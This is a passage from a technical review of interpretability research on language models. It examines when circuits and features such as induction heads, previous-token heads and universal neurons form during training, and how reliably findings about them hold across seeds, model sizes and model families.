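The "sharp" rise was on average no faster per billion tokens than the gradual ones. It looks sharp on a logarithmic axis because it happened later, when each doubling covers far more training. Linear and logarithmic scales are both valid, so researchers who claim that one model changed more abruptly than another should name the scale they used unless the claim holds on both. Running the same count on a few checkpoints between steps 56,000 and 126,000 would show whether a faster change occurred in that interval.

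Xu says OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on the same corpus, DCLM, and therefore attributes the difference in shape between them to architecture. The argument fails if Ai2 used different data for the two, so it's worth comparing the training data listed on their model cards before building on it. Even with identical data, one run of each model isn't enough to separate the effect of architecture from that of the seed.

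Wide spacing between checkpoints can also make a part seem to appear later than it did. Xu's main series for Pythia-1B skips from step 512 to step 3,000, so the induction heads first appear in it at about 6 billion tokens. But a separate check of the test's noise level included step 1,000, where the best head already scored 125 times the baseline. At least one induction head had therefore formed by 2.1 billion tokens, in line with the earlier studies. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has several induction heads, so we can conclude only that they formed before then.

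One ordering holds despite these problems. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, induction heads were in place long before half of all heads had become sinks, which happened by 264 and 419 billion tokens respectively. The token counts differ more than tenfold in each model, too much for the missing checkpoints to reverse the order.

### The order in which abilities appear

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a task with several steps that could emerge separately. The prompt lists sentences followed by invented labels, such as "foo" after each sentence about food and "bar" after each film review. The model then has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao worked out a circuit for this in three finished models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and then tested for its effects at checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 7B:

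- **Copying:** when labels in the prompt repeat, the model answers with one of them.
- **Withholding:** when no label has repeated, the model does not answer with a label.
- **Matching by class:** the model prefers the label that followed sentences of the same kind, even if each label has occurred only once.

Gao and Gao report that copying appears first, then withholding, then matching by class. Both models were already copying at the first checkpoint tested. The 1B model gave a label on 60% of prompts without repeated labels at 315 billion tokens and on 13% at 839 billion, so withholding developed between those points. The 7B model was already withholding at its first checkpoint, at 42 billion tokens, and could match by class by 630 billion. The 1B model never learned to match by class.

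Neither model shows the whole sequence. The evidence that withholding follows copying is from the 1B model, and the evidence that matching comes last is from the 7B model. Each measurement also used only 30 prompts. When matching first appeared in the 7B model, its accuracy was 67%, or about 20 of the 30 prompts, while guessing between the two labels being compared would get about 15. Gao and Gao argue that the circuit requires this order, since a model can't hold back from copying before it can copy. Their argument makes the result more plausible, but a replication in a third model with closer checkpoints would be more informative than another argument. Gao and Gao also tried Pythia-1.4B, but it was at chance at all six checkpoints.

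In the same experiment, the effect of ablating the duplicate-token heads changed direction during training. In early checkpoints of the 7B model, the ablation made the model more likely to give a label when none had repeated. In the trained 7B model it had the opposite effect, as it did in Qwen3-4B, where Gao and Gao first found the circuit. The trained 1B model still behaved like the early 7B model, and ablation raised the share of prompts that received a label from 17% to 73%. The checkpoints suggest that the 1B model stopped at a stage the 7B model passed through. Comparing only the two trained models would have suggested instead that they use these heads differently because of their size.

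Liu and colleagues looked for a common order of learning across model families, using 91 short tasks and about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. Models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to, then to change letters to upper case, then to change a word's grammatical form, and then to translate. The rank correlation between two models' orderings averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs. The lowest was 0.64, between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-410M, while OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B had a correlation of 0.93.

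These correlations are impressive for models that differ in data, size and architecture, but they may overstate the agreement. Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so two models that fail at the same hard tasks count as agreeing about them. The order is also coarse. Induction heads, successor heads and Name Movers all form in Pythia within the first 10 billion tokens, which is less than the typical gap between checkpoints in this study, so the study can't show the order of anything that happens in that period.

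They also built some tasks by combining simpler ones, for example putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in three it emerged before both. In those three cases, either the model probably isn't doing the task by combining the parts, or the tests of the parts are harder than they look. The second explanation seems likely, since all three involve naming a word's first letter, and models read tokens rather than letters.

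Liu and colleagues suggest that a circuit for the task may form when a model passes the threshold. They did not look for the circuits, so they showed that abilities appear in a shared order but not whether the underlying components do.

### Previous-token heads across nine seeds

Trott studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds at each size. Trott ran each model on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, averaged each head's attention from each token to the one before it, then took the head with the highest average in the model.

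The highest score began to climb at a similar point in all the models, between steps 512 and 2,000, and a single curve fitted to every seed and size explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. These correlations are not convincing on their own, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same point will correlate strongly. The narrow range of starting points is better evidence, but only a few checkpoints fall within it, so the seeds agree to within a factor of about four in training steps.

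Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores. The learning rate is unlikely to explain this, because it is lower in the larger models, which should slow them down. However, all these runs raise the learning rate from near zero over roughly the first 1,500 to 2,000 steps, and Van der Wal and colleagues note that the models' internal representations change at a speed that roughly follows this schedule. The shared starting point could therefore depend partly on the schedule. New runs that raise the learning rate over more or fewer steps would test this.

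The heads' positions were much less regular. In Pythia-14M, the main previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Relative depth varied even more across model sizes, though the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers. We can therefore expect a previous-token head to form at around step 1,000 in a new seed, but not necessarily in layer 3.

Trott measured only where heads attend and did not ablate them, so the experiment shows that the attention pattern recurs, not that every model uses it for the same purpose.

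### A head for telling meanings apart

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did run ablations, on a task with more linguistic content. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's internal representations of the word in such pairs of sentences, and tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M.

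Pythia-14M had nearly reached its final score by step 2,000, or 1.4% of the way through training. At about the same time, two heads in layer 3 began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. Ablating these heads lowered the score much more than ablating two others in the same layer.

The relative importance of the two heads changed during training. Ablating head (3,1) did most of its damage early, and ablating head (3,2) did most of its damage later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". The heads also behaved somewhat differently. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", but head (3,2) attended to "of". So head (3,2), which mattered more by the end, was mostly a previous-token head, and it helped because the informative word usually came directly before the noun. Someone who analyzed only the final checkpoint could easily have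 missed head (3,1), the more specialized of the two.

In nine further seeds of Pythia-14M, the main change again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. Trott found the same split for previous-token heads in the same models, and given how head (3,2) behaves, the two studies may have found the same heads. If so, they aren't independent confirmations. Rivière and Trott repeated only the measurements of performance and attention in the other seeds, so it is unknown whether the role also passes from one head to another in those seeds.

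In the larger model, Pythia-410M, ablating six candidate heads had about a thirtieth of the effect it had in Pythia-14M, and by the last layer it did no more damage than ablating the control heads. Other heads may be able to perform the same function, since Pythia-410M has 16 times as many heads. Some of its candidate heads did attend to the informative word regardless of its position or whether it was a noun or a verb, which none of Pythia-14M's heads did.

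### Stable runs and outliers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared whole models across seeds, using all 50 PolyPythias runs, and found them very similar in most respects. They trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment. The probes began to improve at about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

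The runs agreed less on individual questions. The researchers compared answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On multiple-choice questions, runs of the same size had a kappa of about 0.7 at step 1,000 but only about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. Agreement probably peaked early because the runs tended to give the same wrong answers. For most of training, two runs can have nearly the same accuracy but often give different answers. A circuit that explains why one run gets a particular question right may therefore not apply to another run, which may get that question wrong.

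Van der Wal and colleagues wanted to see when the two outlier 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, began to go wrong. They calculated statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their average size and spread, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two outliers left that order long before their accuracy fell, and later returned to an earlier state.

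This did not provide a usable early warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps. The method fitted the accuracy of the 410M runs almost perfectly, but there were only ten runs, so the fit mainly shows that the method can separate two bad runs from eight good ones. For someone with only one run, checking the loss for spikes is a simpler precaution, and it would have caught both outliers.

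The 410M runs were also the least regular in their timing. In the 160M model, every run moved from the first state to the second at around step 2,000. In the 410M model, the runs made this move at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of more than 22,000 steps, even without the two outliers. Because 410M is the largest size with several public seeds, its irregularity is a reason to be cautious about assuming that models a hundred times larger will be as regular as small ones.

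### How few neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared single neurons across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. They recorded each neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and correlated it with that of every neuron in the other models. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

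The mechanisms that recurred across random seeds usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some make a particular set of next tokens more or less likely, some change how confident the model's prediction is, and some switch off attention heads.

This result is compatible with the regularity of previous-token heads because the two studies measured different things. Trott checked whether each model has at least one head that does a given job, while Gurnee and colleagues measured how many of a model's neurons have a match in other models. Five models could all detect the same things and still have few matching neurons if each spread the detection over its neurons differently. The low match rate shows that a finding about an arbitrary neuron in one model probably won't apply to any single neuron in a model trained from another seed, but it doesn't show that 95% of what a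 model learns is specific to its seed.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed the recurring neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in the deeper layers. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage remained so at later stages. Ablating universal neurons significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Universal neurons seem more stable than the induction heads in Xu's study, although neurons with counterparts in four other models are by definition unusually reliable.

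### Tracking features with crosscoders

If models spread the same feature over different neurons, researchers need a way to compare the features themselves. Separately fitted sparse autoencoders don't provide this, because nothing links the features in one list to those in another. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list for several checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies it to the pretraining of language models:

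1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on.
2. Combine them into a single set of feature values, *f*, most of which are zero for any given token.
3. Use a separate decoder for each checkpoint *c* to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the shared features: *â*_c = *W*_c *f* + *b*_c.
4. Train the whole system to make the rebuilding errors small while penalizing it for using many features.

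Each feature has a column in each decoder *W*_c, which gives the direction that the feature adds to that checkpoint's activations. The column's length shows how strongly the feature is present. If the lengths are 0 at step 512, 0.3 at step 1,000 and 0.9 at step 2,000, the feature was absent at step 512, had begun to form by step 1,000 and was three times as strong by step 2,000. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the same method on models trained on a series of tasks. It also tracks changes in the column's direction, which show a feature being rewritten as the model learns something new.

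A weak or rare feature can look like a missing one, because the penalty pushes the length of a feature's column towards zero when the feature contributes little at that checkpoint. Like a probe, a crosscoder shows only that information is present, so researchers still have to ablate the feature at each checkpoint to find out whether the model uses it. They also can't see what happened between checkpoints.

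Researchers could also fit a crosscoder to the final models from several seeds, rather than to checkpoints from one run. This could test whether features recur across seeds more often than neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1–5% of neurons recur.

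## Judging whether a trend across sizes is convincing

Researchers who repeat an analysis at several model sizes usually want to know what they would find in a model larger than any they tested. How much they can infer about that model depends partly on how the results change with size. The table shows invented counts of the attention heads that a task depends on in four models of increasing size.

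| Shape | Counts, smallest model first | What to expect in a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5, 6, 5, 6 | About the same number |
| Steady | 4, 7, 11, 16 | More heads, though how many more depends on the curve one fits |
| Threshold | 0, 0, 0, 9 | Probably some heads, but no particular number |
| Reversal | 12, 7, 4, 10 | Possibly more, possibly fewer |

A trend can look flat because the test is coarse or changes between models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lists between 3 and 11 heads in the induction circuit of each of five models, from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to OLMoE, and concludes that a small circuit of fixed size performs induction. But the GPT-2 count ranges from 3 to 6 depending on the threshold, and the highest count, for Pythia-410M, comes from a screen of all the model's heads. Differences of this size between tests could hide a moderate trend in either direction.

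*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports one of the better-supported steady trends. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples. The researchers ablated each type in 12 models, including seven Pythia sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When ablating one type, they left the strongest heads of the other type in place, and they used random heads as a baseline. The two types mattered about equally to accuracy in the 70M model, but function-vector heads mattered increasingly more than induction heads as size grew. Above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random ones.

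Even this trend holds for only one measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* used a different one, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap between the two kinds of head shrank as models grew. Anyone predicting what happens in a larger model therefore has to specify which measure the prediction is about.

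### How little a few sizes prove

If size had no effect and the order of results were random, three model sizes would show a steady rise or fall 1 time in 3, because two of the six possible orders are steady trends. For *n* sizes the chance is 2/*n*!, which is 1 in 12 for four sizes and 1 in 60 for five. At least five sizes are therefore needed to get below the conventional threshold of 1 in 20. If the researcher predicted the direction in advance, the chances are halved and four sizes are enough.

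Measuring several things raises the chance of finding a false trend. With three sizes and four unrelated measures, at least one measure will consistently rise or fall with size by chance 80% of the time, since 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80. Readers can't allow for this if a paper reports only the measure that showed a trend.

Results from five model sizes can support a claim about an effect's direction without settling its magnitude. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a period early in training when Pythia models do worse than chance at the indirect object task. The researchers replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a similar prompt that had no repeated name. This improved the score in all five models from 70M to 1.4B, by 1.81, 0.77, 0.15, 0.49 and 0.37 respectively. Every confidence interval was above zero, so the claim that this MLP's information about repetition harms the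 prediction held at all five sizes.

The claim that the harm shrinks with size is weaker. The larger model shows less harm in eight of the ten possible pairs of models. Five results in random order would show a trend at least this consistent, in either direction, 23% of the time.

### Why more prompts do not replace more models

Testing a model on more prompts gives a more precise measurement of that model. It does not show how much the result would change if developers trained the model again. For a single run, the variance of a score is roughly:

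variance between runs + (variance between prompts ÷ number of prompts)

Suppose a head's score has a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds and 10 points between prompts. With one seed and 100 prompts, the standard error is √(16 + 1), or about 4.1 points. With 10,000 prompts, it is still 4.0. Averaging four seeds with 100 prompts each would reduce it to about 2.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) shows how to count replications properly. One test compared two formulas on 192 passages in each of 14 models, which gave 2,688 comparisons. But the 14 models came from seven families, and models in a family share much of their training, so Picozzi counted each family once. All seven favoured the same formula. If each family's result were a coin flip, the chance of all seven favouring that formula would be 1 in 2⁷, or 1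 in 128. Treating all 2,688 comparisons as independent would have given a far smaller probability and overstated the evidence.

Results can vary greatly between seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while others of the same size did. All ten models succeeded at 160M and at 410M. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among models of the same size.

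This variation can change the apparent shape of a trend. Suppose a model's chance of learning a task rises gradually across three sizes, from 30% to 50% to 70%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a clean threshold, with failures at smaller sizes and successes at larger ones. In another 30% of cases, a smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails, which looks like a reversal. In the remaining 21%, all three models get the same result, so the trend looks flat.

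In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on counting and addition, then tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. With the same data and settings, accuracy improved smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size. The average among successful runs kept rising, so the drop came from fewer runs succeeding.

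### How the choice of questions changed a trend

*Architecture, Not Scale* measured how many attention heads must be ablated to break factual recall on prompts such as "The capital of France is". It ablated heads one at a time in greedy order until accuracy had fallen by 80%. It ran this test once on the facts each model could recall and once on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models could recall.

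| Model | Heads in the model | Facts it knew | Heads to ablate, own facts | Heads to ablate, shared facts | Share of all heads, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 91 | 135 | 135 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 265 | 36 | 50 | 13% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 357 | 4 | 93 | 9% |

As model size increases, the number of heads falls from 135 to 36 to 4 on each model's own facts, but on the shared facts it falls from 135 to 50, then rises to 93. The first set of results alone could mislead a reader into concluding that larger models store the ability in ever fewer heads.

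This is probably because the larger models' own facts are harder. Nearly all of Pythia-160M's facts are in the shared set, so its two tests are almost the same. But 273 of the 357 facts in Pythia-6.9B's own set were too hard for at least one of the smaller models. Pythia-6.9B also favored the right answer less strongly on its own set, with an average logit gap of 0.65, compared with 1.10 on the shared facts. A small disturbance can overturn an answer with a narrow lead. The harder facts make up 76% of the set, so losing them alone could bring the model close to the 80% cutoff. Much of the fall from 135 to 4 may therefore reflect fragile answers instead of a more concentrated circuit.

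The shared facts are a fairer test, but Pythia-160M largely determines which facts qualify, so the set is easy for a small model and very easy for a large one. Researchers could also group facts by logit gap and compare the models on facts they answer with equal confidence.

The last column gives a third trend from the same experiment. The share of a model's heads needed on shared facts falls with each increase in model size. With three sizes, each of these measures would rise at every step or fall at every step by chance 1 time in 3, so these data aren't enough to tell which description will hold in a larger model.

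### Grouped-query attention and differences between families

The main claim of *Architecture, Not Scale* is about grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads share keys and values. Queries and keys determine a head's attention weights, and values are the information it copies. In Pythia's standard attention, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values.

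The Qwen2.5 models were much easier to break:

| Task | Ablations needed in Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Ablations needed in Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Shared facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The paper concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, but part of the contrast comes from how heads are counted. Ablating one shared set of values silences every query head in the group, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two models. The six ablations needed for induction in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore silence between 7 and 42 query heads, depending on how many groups they affect, while Pythia-6.9B needed 28.

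The paper acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too, with a question-and-answer format for the Qwen2.5 models and plain sentences for the Pythia models. Testing three sizes in each family doesn't solve this, because the models within each family share the same training data, so the experiment still has only one example of each type of attention.

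According to the paper, grouped-query attention is the simplest explanation, and a proper test would need matched models trained with and without it. An easier check would be to compare OLMo 2 32B, which has grouped-query attention, with OLMo 2 13B, which doesn't. The two models also differ in size and amount of training, but they share a developer and most of the recipe.

The paper also describes a sudden change between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models, after which factual recall depends on a single point in the first layer. According to the text, breaking recall in the 0.5B model takes eight ablations, but the table lists one. If the table is right, the number of ablations needed did not change. The location still changed, since ablating the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model and by more than 90% in the larger two.

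### Breaking the circuit or breaking the model

The damage from ablating layer 0, the first layer, is also hard to interpret. Every later layer uses its output, so an ablation there could ruin a model's handling of any text. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important heads for factual recall share their keys and values with the most important heads for the indirect object task. These tasks have little in common, which suggests that the heads do something more general than either task.

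The paper compared the effect with ablations in other layers, which did no harm and sometimes helped. That comparison doesn't show whether this group of heads is special or the whole layer is. Xu's random ablations in the first layer of OLMo 1B also did heavy damage. It would help to ablate the other groups in layer 0 and to measure the model's loss on unrelated text before and after the ablation. If the loss rises sharply, the model depends on that group for more than factual recall, and the count of one doesn't measure how concentrated the factual recall circuit is.

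After the ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong name in the indirect object task a higher logit than the correct one, with a logit difference of −1.03, instead of scoring the two names equally. This is some evidence of a more specific effect, but the wrong name occurs twice in the sentence, and a badly damaged model might give it a higher logit for that reason alone.

### A circuit that one test missed

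*Architecture, Not Scale* reports that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit, because ablating up to 20 heads did no meaningful damage. But the model was failing the test before any heads were ablated. It read random tokens that contained the pair A B once and A again later, and it had to predict B. Its loss on B was 7.7 higher than chance, so it typically gave B about 2,000 times less probability than random guessing would. Because the test did not elicit induction, the ablations could not show which heads support it.

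Other results show that Pythia-160M does have induction heads. In the same paper, the model's best head has an induction score of 0.67. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its indirect object circuit, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists them in a published circuit for the same model. Baherwani and colleagues found that all ten seeds of the 160M model could continue a repeated sequence and traced this to previous-token and copying heads. Their prompt repeated a longer pattern instead of a single random pair, which may explain why the model succeeded.

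Without Pythia-160M, the trend for induction rests on two counts, 22 heads in the 1.4B model and 28 in the 6.9B model. Any two different counts show either a rise or a fall, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They also don't clearly show that the circuit becomes more spread out, because the number of heads rises while their share of the model's heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

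*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many apparent jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

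Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Exact-match scoring therefore makes the model's steady improvement look sudden.

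Small tests exaggerate the effect. At *p* = 0.3, the model would get about 1 answer in 400 exactly right, so on a test of 100 questions it would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers from GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting errors, and the jumps in score between model sizes became smooth curves. With larger tests, even the smaller models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under either exact match or multiple choice scoring, both of which give full marks or none.

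Later work found jumps that this explanation does not cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy or the probability of the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different random seeds, then continued training each copy on text that included 10% multiple-choice questions. The runs split into a group that consistently answered in the required format and a group that failed to. The split also appeared in the loss, so it was not an artifact of pass/fail scoring. With the 1.5B model, all the runs learned the format. The difference between runs that had learned the format and runs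 that hadn't was real, but the size at which a single series of models appeared to jump depended on the seed.

However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang re-examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Pooling models could hide jumps that happen at different sizes in different families, so this result doesn't rule out a jump within one family. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

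Circuit analysis also uses thresholds. Under Tigges and colleagues' 10% threshold for Name Movers, a head that went from 9% to 11% between two sizes would look like a new component. Counting the heads needed to do 80% damage has the same weakness. Plotting the underlying scores would show whether a component appeared suddenly or its score just rose slightly past the threshold.

### Planning in Qwen3

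In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for a threshold in both what models do and the mechanism behind it. Their main task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They counted a model as planning only if it had an internal representation of the later word that caused the model both to write that word and to choose suitable words before it.

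The experiments covered Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the 32B model for behaviour only. The two smallest always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models wrote "an" in a growing share of the sentences that required it, but the share passed 80% only at 14B. A related test suggests that the smaller models could find the noun but failed to use it to choose the article. In sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models below 14B could work out that the answer was 1 but still wrote "are".

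To look inside the models, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. They found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article, and tested them in two ways:

- **Ablation:** when a model had correctly written "an", setting the planning features to zero made that choice less likely.
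- **Amplification:** when a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Amplifying random features did not help.

Both interventions also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many active whether it succeeded or failed, and the two smallest models rarely had any.

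The planning mechanism was partly in place well before performance became reliable. The 14B threshold depends on the chosen cutoff, since the share of correct "an" answers rose smoothly from 4B to 14B. A researcher who looked only at which models passed 80% would have reported a jump and missed the gradual improvement. The evidence for a threshold in the mechanism is stronger, because the two smallest models almost never had planning features active. But Hanna and Ameisen had to use a separately fitted transcoder for each model, and a poorly fitted one could miss features that exist.

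The results also don't support a single size at which planning begins. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme ahead of time, but even the 14B model seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan task by task. If so, someone studying a larger Qwen3 model could expect it to choose "an" correctly, but couldn't infer from this that it plans whole lines of verse. The study covered only one model family, so planning might appear at different sizes in others.

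### Testing a trend by prediction

The most direct way to test a trend is to use it to predict a result in a new model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), with models they had designed to be interpretable. Each model passes information through a layer of about 33,000 named concepts, plus unnamed ones that it learns itself, before producing its output. The team trained small models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets, fitted curves to the results, and extrapolated to an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B.

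They also trained small models without the concept layer, using the same data and underlying design. This gives a controlled comparison, which was missing for grouped-query attention.

For the model's loss, they used a standard formula:

loss = *L* + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is a minimum that the loss approaches but never reaches. The other values come from fitting the curve. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for the 8B model, whose actual loss was 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic axes, which has no minimum, predicted 2.25. So a steady trend in the small models was consistent with quite different predictions for the large one.

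The predictions for interpretability were more mixed. The table compares two types of curve for three of the measures: how much of the output passes through the concepts, how well the words a concept promotes match its label, and how much the named and unnamed concepts overlap.

| Measure | Predicted from compute alone | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual value at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
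| Share of output through concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match with labels (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the overlap score at 8B as better than predicted, but it was better only than the first curve predicted, and much worse than the second predicted. A curve that fits the data closely can still predict poorly outside their range. The second curve explained 94% of the variation in overlap among the small models, compared with 75% for the first, but made the larger error at 8B.

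The test had other limits. The small models were trained on web text, while the 8B model's data also included synthetic text, code and mathematics, so a prediction for the 8B model could be wrong because of the data rather than the size. The test included only one 8B model. The team left it out when fitting the curves, but the paper does not say that they chose the formulas before seeing the 8B model's results.

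Picozzi fixed a prediction in advance and tested it on new model families instead of larger models. The study measured how strongly a model's next-token probabilities respond to small changes in its final internal state. Some directions of change have a large effect and others almost none. Picozzi predicted the full ranking of these strengths by multiplying each token's probability by the square of the distance between the token's direction in the output layer and the average direction, then sorting the results from largest to smallest.

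Picozzi made the design choices using Pythia and GPT-2, then tested the predictions on nine models from five other families, including Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. The measured strengths stayed hidden until the predictions were final. For the 8th to 32nd strongest directions, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23. These errors were 5 to 9 times smaller than those from assuming all directions were equally strong.

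This is good evidence that the relation holds beyond Pythia and GPT-2. The result is less surprising than correctly predicting a circuit would be, because the formula uses the new model's own probabilities and output weights, which theory already links to the predicted quantity. The nine models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the test gives little evidence about much larger ones.

In a second test, Picozzi fitted a relation between prediction error and similarity to human word choices on Pythia alone, then applied it unchanged to five OLMo 2 checkpoints and five other models, where it gave a correlation of 0.76. The plot has 160 points, but they come from only ten models, five of which are checkpoints from one training run.

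Predictions can also be made across seeds. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in seed, and used the formation of the previous-token head to forecast when induction would appear. The two events ranked the runs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In half of the runs, the warning came at least 975 steps before induction appeared. In all 15 held-out runs, induction appeared within a forecast window of 300 steps. Howe also specified in advance which results would count as failures, and reports that four of these occurred during the research.

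### Requirements for a convincing trend

1. **At least five sizes, with several seeds where possible.** Three sizes line up by chance 1 time in 3, and with one run per size a gradual change can look like a threshold or a reversal.
2. **Statistics that count models or families, not prompts.** Picozzi's 2,688 comparisons amounted to seven independent votes.
3. **The same result for different questions and units.** Factual recall in Pythia gave a falling count on each model's own facts, a reversal on shared facts, and a falling share of heads.
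4. **One family, or several families of each type.** With only Pythia and Qwen2.5, the effect of grouped-query attention is inseparable from that of data and tokenizer.
5. **Controls from the same layer and a test on unrelated text.** Without these, the layer-0 ablation in Qwen2.5 may have broken the whole model.
6. **A passed competence check at every size.** Pythia-160M appeared to have no induction circuit because it failed the particular test.
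7. **Continuous scores alongside pass marks.** The 80% line hid the gradual improvement in Qwen3's choice of "an".
8. **A prediction for a new model, with the formula fixed beforehand.** Two reasonable curves missed Steerling-8B's overlap score in opposite directions.

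## How often findings survive in larger models and other families

No survey has established how often interpretability findings hold in another model. Researchers keep no register of attempts, so unpublished failures can't be counted. The cases below are a poor basis for estimating a rate, because researchers chose which findings to test and which results to publish.

### Attempts at a systematic count

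Several papers from 2026 examined sets of interpretability studies, mostly for purposes other than checking whether findings hold in larger models or other families. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored AI agents on reproducing 16 papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) checked whether ten papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

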